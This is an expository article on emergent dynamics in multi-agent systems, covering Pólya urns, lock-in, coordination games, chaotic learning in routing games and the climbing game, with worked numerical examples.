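# Emergent dynamics in multi-agent systems: path dependence, non-linear behaviour and miscoordination

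## How feedback and history shape what a group of agents does

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose choices affect one another. An agent here is a program that observes something, chooses actions and is affected by the results, such as a trading program that reads prices and places orders, or a language model with memory and tools that writes code alongside other models. Researchers call a pattern emergent when it arises from the agents' interactions and wasn't programmed into any one of them. For example, a market can crash even though no trading program contains an instruction to crash it.

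Groups of agents can behave in ways that are hard to predict from the agents alone. Their behaviour may be path-dependent, meaning that the final outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the rules and the agents. It may also be non-linear, meaning that effects are out of proportion to their causes, so a small change may have no effect or a very large one. Finally, the agents may miscoordinate, missing an outcome that would suit them all even though their goals are compatible and each does its own task well. Developers seldom look for these effects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), points out that companies build and test their AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact.

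These ideas are older than modern AI. Mathematicians and economists worked out most of them during the twentieth century, using examples such as coloured balls, typewriters and video recorders, and their small models are still the easiest introduction.

### Feedback and the Pólya urn

Feedback occurs when the outcome of earlier choices affects later ones. Negative feedback counteracts a change. For example, each new hydroelectric dam uses up a good site, so the next dam costs more and builders turn to other sources of power. Positive feedback amplifies a change. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), W. Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. The more drivers keep to one side, the safer that side becomes for the next driver. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone ends up on it.

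The Pólya urn is a simple process in which chance events have a lasting effect. George Pólya introduced it in the 1920s, partly to model the spread of disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat this indefinitely. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If you draw red, two of the three balls are then red, so the chance of a second red is 2/3, and the chance of a third after that is 3/4. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice what a fair coin would give. After those three draws, four of the five balls are red.

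As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the share of red by less, so the share settles. The first draw moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, but once the urn holds a hundred balls, no single draw can move it by a full percentage point. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, shows that the long-run share is itself random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Before the first draw, the urn is therefore as likely to end up between 10 and 20 per cent red as between 50 and 60. The first few draws can greatly change these odds. If the first three are all red, the chance that the long-run share of red falls below some value x is x⁴, so the chance that red ends up in the minority is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16.

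The state of this urn depends on how many times each colour has been drawn, not on the order of the draws. Each order of two reds and a blue has probability 1/12 and leaves the same urn. On average, the next draw leaves each colour's share unchanged, so the process does not push the shares towards any particular value, and chance imbalances persist without growing.

A small change to the rule removes the influence of history on the long-run share. In a version that Bernard Friedman studied in 1949, each draw also adds some balls of the colour that did not come up. Even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, Pemantle reports that the share tends to one half, whatever happened early on. The 1,000 balls leave the share unchanged on average, just as in Pólya's urn, while the single ball pulls it slightly towards one half. This weak negative feedback continues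 for as long as balls are drawn.

Changing the rule in the opposite direction can make a colour with 60 per cent of the balls come up, say, 70 per cent of the time. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) analyses a wide class of urns in which the chance of adding a colour is a non-linear function of its present share. Self-reinforcing systems of this type typically have several possible end states, and early random fluctuations determine which one the system reaches.

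### Arthur's competing technologies

Arthur's best-known model, published in its final form in 1989, replaces the balls with agents who choose between two technologies, A and B. The agents arrive at a market one at a time, in random order, and each adopts one technology permanently. Half of them, the R-agents, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-agents, prefer B. Both types also get more from a technology when more agents have already adopted it, because users find its faults and makers improve it.

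Consider six agents, three R-agents that prefer technology A and three S-agents that prefer B. Each agent gains 2.5 points from choosing the technology it prefers, plus 1 point for each earlier adopter of the technology it chooses. If the two types arrive alternately, each agent follows its own preference and the technologies finish with three adopters each. If the three R-agents arrive first, the first S-agent would gain 2.5 points from B but 3 from A, so it chooses A, as do the other two S-agents, and all six end up on A. If the S-agents arrive first, all six end up on B. The agents and payoffs are the same in all three cases, and only the order of arrival differs. The outcome is therefore path dependent in the full sense, unlike that of Pólya's urn.

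If agents keep arriving, each one raises or lowers A's lead over B by one with equal probability until one technology leads by three. From then on, both types choose the leading technology, so its lead can only grow. Economists call this lock-in, and with these numbers it takes nine arrivals on average to happen. A starts with an even chance of winning, which rises to 2/3 if the first arrival is an R-agent and to 5/6 if the second is too.

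Arthur concluded that the technology that wins a market with such increasing returns need not be the better one in the long run, and that an observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. Small corrections also stop working. When A is 50 adopters ahead, a subsidy of 47 points for choosing B does not change the next arrival's choice, whatever its type, while a subsidy of 48 leads an S-agent to choose B. If returns diminish instead, so that each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next one, the technology that has fallen behind catches up, and the market splits evenly whatever the order of arrival.

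The model's result is strong partly because of what Arthur left out. An agent cannot delay its choice when its turn comes, and its payoff depends on past adopters but not on future ones. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract early adopters.

### A group on the worse of two options

Arthur's agents each choose once, but in many groups agents meet repeatedly and can change their choices. The standard way to study such groups is with a coordination game. Suppose agents meet in pairs and each plays A or B. Each gets 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and nothing if their choices differ.

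If a share p of the others play A, the average payoff is 2p for playing A and 1 − p for playing B. A is the better reply only when 2p is larger than 1 − p, which happens when more than a third of the others play A.

Suppose the agents now revise their choices a few at a time, each taking whichever option has the higher payoff at that moment. If 40 per cent start on A, then A yields 0.8 and B yields 0.6. Some agents move to A, which raises A's payoff further, and the whole group ends up there. If 30 per cent start on A, then A yields 0.6 and B yields 0.7, and the whole group ends up on B. An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that the population moves towards and stays in. This process has two, all-A and all-B. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction. Here, the basin of all-A is every starting share of A above one third, and the basin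 of all-B is every share below it. One third is the tipping point, the value past which the group moves towards the other attractor. Raising the starting share from 10 to 30 per cent therefore still leads to all-B, but raising it from 30 to 35 per cent changes the outcome to all-A.

Both attractors are also equilibria, combinations of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own choice. This is why a group on B stays on B. Each agent is getting 1, and an agent that tries A alone gets 0. Everyone would do better if all played A, and there is no disagreement about that, but no agent can get there by its own move. More than a third of the group would have to switch more or less together. (The smallest share of agents fixed on an alternative that makes the rest adopt it is called the critical mass; where a group stays put after the cause that brought it there has gone, the term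 is hysteresis.)

### The dispute over lock-in

None of this shows how often a group gets stuck in a bad state because of its history, or whether anyone could have prevented it. Economists argued over both questions in the 1990s.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the term "path dependence" covered three different claims. First-degree path dependence does no harm. A person who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In the second degree, people make the best choice they can with what they know, but later information makes them regret it. Only the third degree involves an avoidable mistake, because someone knew, or could have known, of a better path that was feasible to take. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are very common. They think the third is rare, and that other writers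 had used the plausibility of the weaker claims to support the strong one.

They object that Arthur left out foresight and the chance to profit from it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B, but B's payoff rises faster as more people adopt it. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is the better choice once there are more than thirty. Adopters who know this and expect that many others will choose B from the beginning. If only a few people know it, they can try to make money by buying the rights to B while it is cheap, paying early adopters to take it, and earning the money back from later ones. The market gets stuck on A only if adopters consider just their own next payoff and those who know better fail to profit from that knowledge.

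Their historical case is the contest between two video recorder formats, Betamax and VHS. Betamax had the early lead, although other writers had used the contest as an example of the worse product winning through such a lead. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS recorders arrived there in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time against Betamax's two, and by the middle of 1979 they were outselling Betamax by more than two to one. Tests found no consistent difference in picture quality. The case is good evidence that an early lead can be overcome when each format has a rich owner with a reason to promote it, but weaker evidence about cases where no format has such an owner.

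The economic historian Paul David had made the QWERTY typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in, and Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked that example. David (2000) replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that their three degrees of path dependence sort outcomes by how good they are, whereas path dependence is a property of the process that leads to them. David uses lock-in to mean only that a system has entered a basin of attraction and will not leave it without an outside push. The state it settles into may be the best available, no worse than the others, or one that everybody would rather have avoided.

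David also thinks the third degree is defined so narrowly that hardly anything could qualify. If all the agents knew they would gain from a move, even after subtracting everything needed to arrange it, they would already have moved. In the coordination game, a hundred agents on B together earn 100 points less per round than they would on A. Suppose it would take 500 points to inform everyone and organise a switch to A, and the group has three rounds left to play. Switching would gain only 300 points, so by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard there is nothing to remedy. The definition therefore leaves out 300 points that the group would have earned, without spending anything, if a few early choices had gone the other way.

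Both sides accept the mechanism but disagree about how easily a group can escape a worse path. Every escape route that Liebowitz and Margolis describe needs someone who can see the better path, stands to gain from it, and has some way to bring the others along. A maker of video recorders meets all three conditions, but a group of programs that each respond only to their own payoffs meets none of them unless a designer builds them in.

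### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The group on B is an example of miscoordination, the term Hammond and colleagues use when agents share a clear goal but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. In the strict version, the agents rank all outcomes identically, like teammates who win a prize together or not at all. They say the same failure also occurs when interests overlap heavily but are not identical. Two self-driving cars on one road may each want to get ahead, but for both of them a collision would be far worse than falling behind.

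Miscoordination differs from conflict, in which agents with different goals reach a result that could be improved for some of them without making the others worse off. Fishing crews that empty a shared lake are in conflict, since each gains by taking more whatever the others do. In collusion, agents cooperate where the public wants them to compete. For example, sellers' programs might jointly keep prices high in a market.

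The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In a pure coordination problem, one agent announcing what it will do can be enough, because it has no reason to lie and the others have no reason not to follow. The same announcement would not save the lake, and better communication among colluding sellers would make the collusion worse.

Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate, even when each is competent at its own task. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different driving rules. One copy learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each copy followed its own convention correctly, and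 either convention works equally well when everyone expects it and follows it. Because the researchers trained the clash in deliberately, the result shows how badly two sound conventions can mix, but it is little evidence of how often such a clash would arise in practice.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They expect it to persist where agents must act in a split second, where sending messages takes a lot of resources or would reveal private information, or where agents do not realise that there is anything to coordinate.

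### What learning adds

So far the agents have followed a simple fixed rule of choosing whichever option gives the higher reward now. Many AI agents also learn, changing how they choose based on results. This process is well understood for a single learner in a stable environment. In a group, however, each agent is part of the others' environment, so every agent's environment changes as the others learn.

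In the coordination game, for example, when 20 per cent of the group play A, an agent that samples both options finds that A pays 0.4 on average and B pays 0.8, so it learns to play B. If the share playing A later rises to 40 per cent, A pays 0.8 and B pays 0.6. The agent's estimate was correct when it made it but is now wrong, even though the rules of the game have not changed. The agent will also find it hard to tell why its payoff fell, since its own choice and everyone else's contributed to the result. Researchers call this second difficulty the credit assignment problem.

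Hammond and colleagues suggest treating a group of learning agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. If the agents do not learn, these quantities are their actions and the state of their surroundings. When agents learn, their strategies also change, and the learning method and its settings, such as how fast each agent updates, determine how. Researchers therefore need to ask whether the group ever reaches an equilibrium, as well as which equilibria exist.

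Agents that learn alongside one another often fail to settle into stable behaviour. In Q-learning, a standard method, an agent estimates how much each action is worth in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every result. Under modest conditions, a single Q-learner is certain to find the best policy, but several with partly opposed interests can cycle indefinitely. Something similar happens in second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a rule meant to make honest bidding the best strategy. When programs learn to bid on behalf of advertisers, their bids can keep changing without converging on what the advertisers think the goods are worth, and the auction loses the property for which its designers chose it.

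Hammond and colleagues call these problems destabilising dynamics. Besides runaway feedback and cycles, they include chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails, and distributional shift, in which an agent faces situations unlike those it was trained for because other agents have adapted. They also include phase transitions, in which a small change in some setting abruptly changes the behaviour of the whole system. For example, learning agents usually try random actions at a rate set by the designer, in case one turns out better than expected. A slight change to that rate can create or destroy equilibria in a game, and the loss to the agents can be arbitrarily large.

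## Learners choosing between two roads: cycles and chaos

Congestion is a form of negative feedback. A road gets slower as more drivers take it, which sends some of them to another road. In Friedman's urn and in Arthur's markets with diminishing returns, negative feedback led to an even split whatever had happened early on. But if drivers respond strongly enough to yesterday's traffic, they overshoot the balance, and the whole group may swing from one road to the other indefinitely or move in a pattern that never repeats.

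*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a very simple case. Each day, a very large number of drivers make the same trip and choose between two roads. The delay on each road is proportional to the traffic on it. The only equilibrium is the split at which both roads take equally long, and this split also gives the lowest average delay. An analyst who looked only at the equilibrium would therefore expect no waste, but whether the drivers ever reach that split depends on how they learn.

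### Multiplicative weights

The drivers use multiplicative weights, a standard learning method in which each driver has a probability of taking each road. At the end of each day, the driver learns the delay on both roads, multiplies each road's probability by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The learning rate ε is between 0 and 1, and a larger ε makes the driver react more strongly to the delays.

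Suppose a driver with a learning rate of 0.1 starts at 50–50, and the delays are 1 on road one and 2 on road two. The update gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for road one and 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 for road two. Dividing both by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.526 and 0.474, so the driver is now slightly more likely to choose the faster road.

If all drivers start with the same probabilities and learn at the same rate, the share of traffic on road one, x, is the same as each driver's probability of taking it. Tomorrow's share, x′, then follows from today's:

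x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b)))

exp is the exponential function and b is the equilibrium share of road one. The number a measures how strongly the group responds. It equals N·ln(1/(1 − ε)), where N is the total traffic, in units that make the two roads' delays per unit of traffic add up to 1. It depends on traffic as well as the learning rate because doubling the number of cars doubles every difference in delay.

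The formula is easier to follow in terms of the odds of taking road one, x/(1 − x). The update multiplies these odds by exp(−a(x − b)) each day. This factor is below 1 when road one has more than its equilibrium share b, so the odds fall, and above 1 when it has less, so they rise. The odds therefore always move toward their equilibrium value, but they may overshoot it.

### When the equilibrium becomes unstable

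Suppose the share is slightly off balance, at b + d. Close to b, a deviation of d in the share is a deviation of d/(b(1 − b)) in the logarithm of the odds. The update subtracts ad from that logarithm. Converting back to a share means multiplying by b(1 − b), so tomorrow's deviation is

d × (1 − a·b(1 − b)).

The factor in brackets is the slope of the map at b. If it lies between 0 and 1, the share approaches b from one side. If it lies between −1 and 0, the share overshoots b each day but lands closer to it each time. If it is below −1, each overshoot is larger than the last. The equilibrium is therefore stable as long as a is less than 2/(b(1 − b)).

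For two identical roads, b is 0.5 and the limit is 8. The table shows the percentage of drivers on road one, starting from 60, for one value of a below the limit and one above it.

| Day | a = 6 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 49.7 | 16.1 |
| Long run | 50 | 85.5 and 14.5 in turn |

At a = 6 the slope is −0.5, so a small deviation halves each day. At a = 10 the slope is −1.5, so a small deviation grows by half each day. It stops growing when it is large enough that the next day's deviation is equal and opposite. When the share is 85.5 per cent, the odds are about 5.9 and the day's factor is exp(−3.55), or about 0.029. Multiplying them gives the next day's odds, about 0.17, which correspond to a share of 14.5 per cent. The day after that, the share returns to 85.5 per cent. Chotibut and colleagues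 show that for identical roads and any a above 8, nearly every starting split leads to a two-day cycle of this kind.

A smaller learning rate raises the amount of traffic the system can take but doesn't remove the limit. At a rate of 0.01, two identical roads become unstable once N passes about 796. At 0.001, the limit is about ten times higher.

### Why the averages look right

The swings increase the average delay. If the delay on each road equals its share of the traffic, every driver waits 0.5 at equilibrium. With a = 10, 85.5 per cent of drivers wait 0.855 on any given day and the other 14.5 per cent wait 0.145, an average of about 0.75. A larger a increases the average further. At a = 20, more than 99 per cent of drivers are on one road on any given day, and the average delay is close to 1, the highest possible.

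Over several weeks, each road carries half the traffic on average and has an average delay of 0.5, so measuring the roads this way would not reveal the problem. Drivers wait longer than 0.5 on average because each road is slowest on the days when most of them take it. A driver who always took road one would wait 0.5 on average, a third less than the others. A learner's regret is the difference between the delay it experienced and the delay it would have had if it had always made the best single choice.

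The share's long-run average equals b for any a and b, even if the share never settles down. Each day changes the logarithm of the odds by −a(x − b), so the total change over many days is −a times the sum of the deviations from b. The odds stay within fixed bounds, so this sum can't keep growing, and the average deviation shrinks to zero. The average delay, however, depends on how widely the share varies. Chotibut and colleagues show that it equals the lowest possible delay times 1 + V/(b(1 − b)), where V is the variance of the share. In the example V is about 0.126, which gives a factor of about 1.5.

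### Unequal roads

If one road is wider than the other, the behaviour is much more complicated. Suppose the equilibrium puts 70 per cent of drivers on road one. The stability limit is then 2/0.21, or about 9.5, and just above it the share again falls into a two-day cycle. At a = 11, road one carries about 90 per cent of drivers one day and 50 per cent the next. Near a = 13 this cycle also becomes unstable, and a four-day cycle replaces it. Mathematicians call such a change in a system's attractors a bifurcation, and they call one that doubles the length of the cycle period-doubling. It happens only once with identical roads, but with unequal roads it is the start of a route to chaos.

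Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every b other than 0.5, a large enough a produces a three-day cycle. The mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke showed in 1975 that a one-variable system of this kind with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length and is chaotic in a precise sense. Li–Yorke chaos means that there is an uncountably large set of starting points from which any two paths come arbitrarily close together again and again, but always separate afterwards. Two cities that follow the same formula and have almost identical traffic today may therefore have quite different traffic next month.

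The unpredictability shows up even when we record only whether each day's split was near balance, too heavy on road one or too heavy on road two. If the drivers settled, every sequence of records would end in an unbroken run of "near balance". In the chaotic case, the number of different sequences that can occur grows exponentially with the number of days.

The theorem guarantees that chaotic starting points exist, but not that a typical start is one of them. A system can be chaotic in this sense even if most paths end in an ordinary cycle. Simulations partly address this limitation. With b = 0.7 and a starting share of 20 per cent, Chotibut and colleagues found that as the value of a increased, the system went from convergence to a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle and finally an irregular path. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) shows that the same two-road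 formula can produce every type of behaviour that is theoretically possible in a one-variable system.

For some values of a and b, the system has two different attractors, although it has only one equilibrium. The split on the first day then determines which pattern the drivers end up in, and so how long their trips take in the long run.

### Objections to the model

Real drivers aren't identical, so Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, gave different groups of drivers their own learning rates and starting probabilities. Many equilibria then exist, because only the overall share of drivers on each road has to match the equilibrium share. For example, if that share is 30 per cent for road one and there are two groups of equal size, they could take it 20 and 40 per cent of the time, or 10 and 50. When all groups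 learn slowly, the population settles at an equilibrium that depends on the starting probabilities and learning rates. When all of them learn fast enough and the roads differ, the system is chaotic. In one simulation, 999 groups with widely varying learning rates and starting probabilities were still moving erratically after 20,000 rounds.

The average over all groups matched the equilibrium, but travellers still faced longer delays than they would have at equilibrium. Bielawski and colleagues found, however, that chaotic dynamics sometimes caused less delay than regular cycles. They describe the outcome as persistent miscoordination because it arises among agents whose interests are strongly aligned.

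Another objection is that the learning rate is fixed. If drivers learn more and more slowly, for example at a rate of 1/√T over T days, theory guarantees that their average regret goes to zero. Chotibut and colleagues reply that the guarantee can take far too long to become useful. The bound on average regret is roughly the worst possible delay times √(ln 2/T). If the worst delay is 1,000 minutes, the bound takes about 690,000 days to fall below one minute. This is only an upper bound, so drivers might do better. But traffic may also grow in the meantime, and growth in proportion to the square root of the number of days is enough to keep the system chaotic forever.

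Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant of it did not settle, and they did worse than simple greedy rules.

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, extend the criticism to other learning methods. They prove that chaos also arises under projected gradient descent, in which each agent shifts probability in proportion to the difference in delay. They also consider delay that grows with the p-th power of traffic. Putting everyone on one road then makes the average delay 2^p times that of an even split (16 times for p = 4), and fast learners can approach that figure. Standard convergence proofs avoid the problem by dividing the learning rate by the worst possible congestion, which in a large population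 makes each agent almost indifferent to the delays it actually meets.

One weakness of these models is that all drivers revise their choices at once. If a random half of them revised each day, a small deviation at a = 10 on identical roads would be multiplied by −0.25 each day instead of −1.5, and the traffic would settle. But staggering the revisions only raises the stability limit on a, in this case from 8 to 16.

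Simulated self-driving cars have had related trouble. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (2025), Psarou, Akman and colleagues used standard algorithms to train cars to choose routes alongside simulated human drivers. Even in trivial cases, the cars often failed to find the best solution or needed very long training, and human drivers could end up with longer trips. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that learning converged better on a two-route network when each car's reward included its effect on others' travel times. These learners are more complicated than multiplicative weights, so their failures may have causes other than overshooting.

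### Rock-paper-scissors and random games

Learning can be chaotic even with small steps and few learners. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by gradually playing successful moves more often. Learning is continuous in their model, so neither player can overshoot. The only equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time.

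A win was worth 1 and a loss −1. Sato and colleagues varied the first player's initial mix of moves and the payoff for a tie, in which one player gained 0, 0.25 or 0.5 and the other lost the same amount. When the tie payoff was 0, the players' strategies circled the equilibrium in regular loops without reaching it. At 0.25, three of the five starting points for which they report detailed figures led to chaos, and at 0.5 four of them did. They identified chaos using the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical paths separate. The largest exponent at a tie payoff of 0.25 was about 0.049, so a small gap grows tenfold in roughly 47 units of time.

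Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together in this game that nobody can tell in advance which type a given starting point will produce. Under chaos, each player's average payoff is the same as at the equilibrium, but payoffs fluctuate more. Chaos is worse for the drivers, because it also increases their average travel time.

Sato and colleagues suggest a reason to expect chaos among clever players. If one player's learning followed a regular pattern, the other could predict it and profit. Behaviour that persists despite such attempts must be either an equilibrium, where there is nothing to gain, or too irregular to predict. This is a conjecture, which they did not test with players who try to forecast each other.

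Rock-paper-scissors might be an unusual game, so Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random to find out what is typical. Each game had two players with 50 possible moves each and payoffs drawn from a normal distribution. The players kept a running score for each move and played high-scoring moves more often, a rule that economists have fitted to experiments with people. If players don't forget past payoffs, this rule amounts to multiplicative weights.

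Galla and Farmer varied how quickly the players forgot old results and how far one player's gain was the other's loss. Learning tended to settle when the players' interests were almost exactly opposed and their memories were short, and to cycle or become chaotic when their payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long. At other settings, the learners could settle at any of a huge number of stable points. The most complicated chaos appeared when payoffs were moderately opposed, and Galla and Farmer say they do not understand why. In the chaotic games, payoffs went through quiet periods and then sudden bursts of large changes, much like prices in financial markets.

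In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) repeated the analysis for larger groups and found that the range of settings in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows.

Random payoffs are a reasonable way to study games without structure, but the games that designers and societies care about usually have some. The two-road game does, and slow learners always settle there. It's also unclear how well the learning rule describes real players. Galla and Farmer note that settings fitted to human experiments fall near or inside the chaotic range, although most of those experiments used games with few moves. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even with two players and two moves each, but says that people would probably change how they learn as the game went on.

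### Learning rules that converge

Researchers have found several ways to make learners settle, and each works under particular conditions. One is the optimistic update, in which the learner reacts to twice the latest cost minus the one before, in effect guessing that the recent change will continue. In a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, this damps the endless circling. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) proved that when two players use optimistic multiplicative weights in such a game, their strategies themselves, not just the averages over time, converge to the equilibrium if there is only one. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (2026) extends the proof to a much broader class of problems with two opposed players, as long as the learning rate is constant and small enough. According to *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*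 (2025), however, no bound on the speed holds for all such games, so convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

The same correction that remedies circling between rivals can destabilise a crowd that shares a resource, such as the drivers on the two roads. Their unstable pattern is a daily reversal, so if today's deviation is d, yesterday's was about −d. The correction takes twice the latest deviation minus the one before, which gives about 3d, so drivers respond about three times as strongly to a swing that was already too large. For identical roads, the stability limit falls from a = 8 to a = 8/3.

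Exploration can also stabilise learning. In smooth versions of Q-learning, the agent picks better actions more often but never stops trying the others. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, proved that any positive amount of exploration leads to a single stable outcome in networks of agents whose gains and losses cancel out. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* (2023) shows that enough exploration has the same effect in every game, but the amount needed depends on the size of the game and the number of players. With many agents, this could mean choosing almost at random. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) gives conditions for stability that do not depend on the total number of agents when each interacts only with its neighbours in a network.

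The stable point isn't quite an equilibrium in the usual sense, because the agents keep making some choices they estimate to be worse. Payoffs may also be lower there than under unstable play. In some games in the 2023 work, payoffs fell as more exploration pushed the agents towards the stable point.

*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) presents a learning rule for congestion games that provably converges to equilibrium from any start. It applies when all players have the same options and every road gets slower with each extra user. Each player responds to its own delays plus an artificial penalty for using roads more or less often than the average player. The penalty disappears once everyone behaves alike, so it doesn't change the equilibrium. Players can estimate the average from the number of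 users on the roads they take, so they don't need to exchange messages.

Progress is slow, however. The guaranteed limit on what a player could still gain by switching falls with the cube root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that everyone adopts the rule.

### Limits on any learning rule

A single rule that always worked would make such special designs unnecessary. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley cast doubt on whether one exists, with a game in which players who respond to the average of each other's past moves end up in a cycle. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that a class of such cycles is stable, so learners who come near one stay near it.

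*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) explains why these failures recur. A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's actions, but not on the other players' payoffs. Multiplicative weights is uncoupled, as are most practical methods, because agents seldom know the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in all games, or even in all games with a single equilibrium.

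One of their examples has three players with two options each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. They can't all succeed, and the only equilibrium is for each to choose at random with equal odds. A slight change to player 3's payoffs can move the equilibrium so that player 1 picks the first option 52 per cent of the time while the other two stay at 50. A rule that finds this new equilibrium must let player 1 stay at 52. Player 1's own payoffs and the others' behaviour are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also let player 1 stay at 52 in the original game, where it should move back to 50. The same reasoning applies to each player, so none has a direct pull back towards its equilibrium odds. These pulls must add up to a negative number for the equilibrium to be stable. Here they add up to zero, and at least one small disturbance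 will grow.

The theorem still allows weaker results. Uncoupled rules can converge in particular families of games, including two-player games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. Some rules stay close to equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. Others reach a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices depend on each other as if they had all seen a common signal, such as a traffic light. The chaos on the two roads isn't a consequence of this theorem, because slower learning would remove it.

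*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the condition that players ignore each other's payoffs. It shows that in some games, no continuous rule that involves no chance and uses only the current strategies leads to equilibrium from every starting point. The main example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. Because the loop has a hole and the space of all strategies does not, the paths cannot all end on the loop. Settling for an approximate equilibrium may not help either, because in some games with payoffs between 0 and 1, no such rule always brings every player to within about 0.09 of their best possible payoff.

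Rules that use chance can get around this result, and some of them almost certainly reach an approximate equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues also show that exact convergence is possible in all games except a negligible set of special cases like the loop. But their method must first compute the equilibria, which may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that this difficulty is unavoidable. If every game had a converging rule whose steps were easy to compute, there would also be a fast general method for computing equilibria, and most computer scientists think no such method exists.

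## The climbing game: agents with one shared goal that miss the best outcome

Many of the learners in the previous section never reached an equilibrium. Others do reach one but still get a poor result, even when they all receive the same rewards. The standard example is the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier (1998) used in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* to study how agents learn to coordinate.

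Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, without communicating. One agent picks a row of the table below, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents get the best outcome, 11, if both choose their first action. Two people who had read the table would probably do so straight away, but the agents don't know the payoffs and have to discover them by playing repeatedly. They usually end up with 7.

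### Q-learning

The estimates that a Q-learner keeps of what its actions are worth are its Q-values. After each round, the agent moves the Q-value of the action it chose part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. If an action has a Q-value of 2 and earns 7, a learning rate of 0.1 raises its Q-value to 2.5. Over many rounds, the Q-value reflects the action's average reward. In tasks with several steps, the agent also adds to r the estimated value of the situation it reaches next, usually discounted.

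To explore, Claus and Boutilier's agents chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. At a high temperature the choice is almost random. As the temperature falls, the agent picks its highest-valued action more often.

Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of agent. An independent learner ignores its partner and keeps one Q-value for each of its three actions. A joint-action learner observes what its partner does and keeps a Q-value for each of the nine cells. It predicts the partner's next action from how often the partner has chosen each one.

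### How the agents get stuck at 7

At first, both agents choose almost at random, and each action earns the following average reward.

| Action | Row agent | Column agent |
|---|---|---|
| First | −6.33 | −6.33 |
| Second | −5.67 | −7.67 |
| Third | 1.67 | 3.67 |

The first action can earn 11, but it loses 30 just as often. Both agents therefore drift towards their third action and settle for a time on a payoff of 5.

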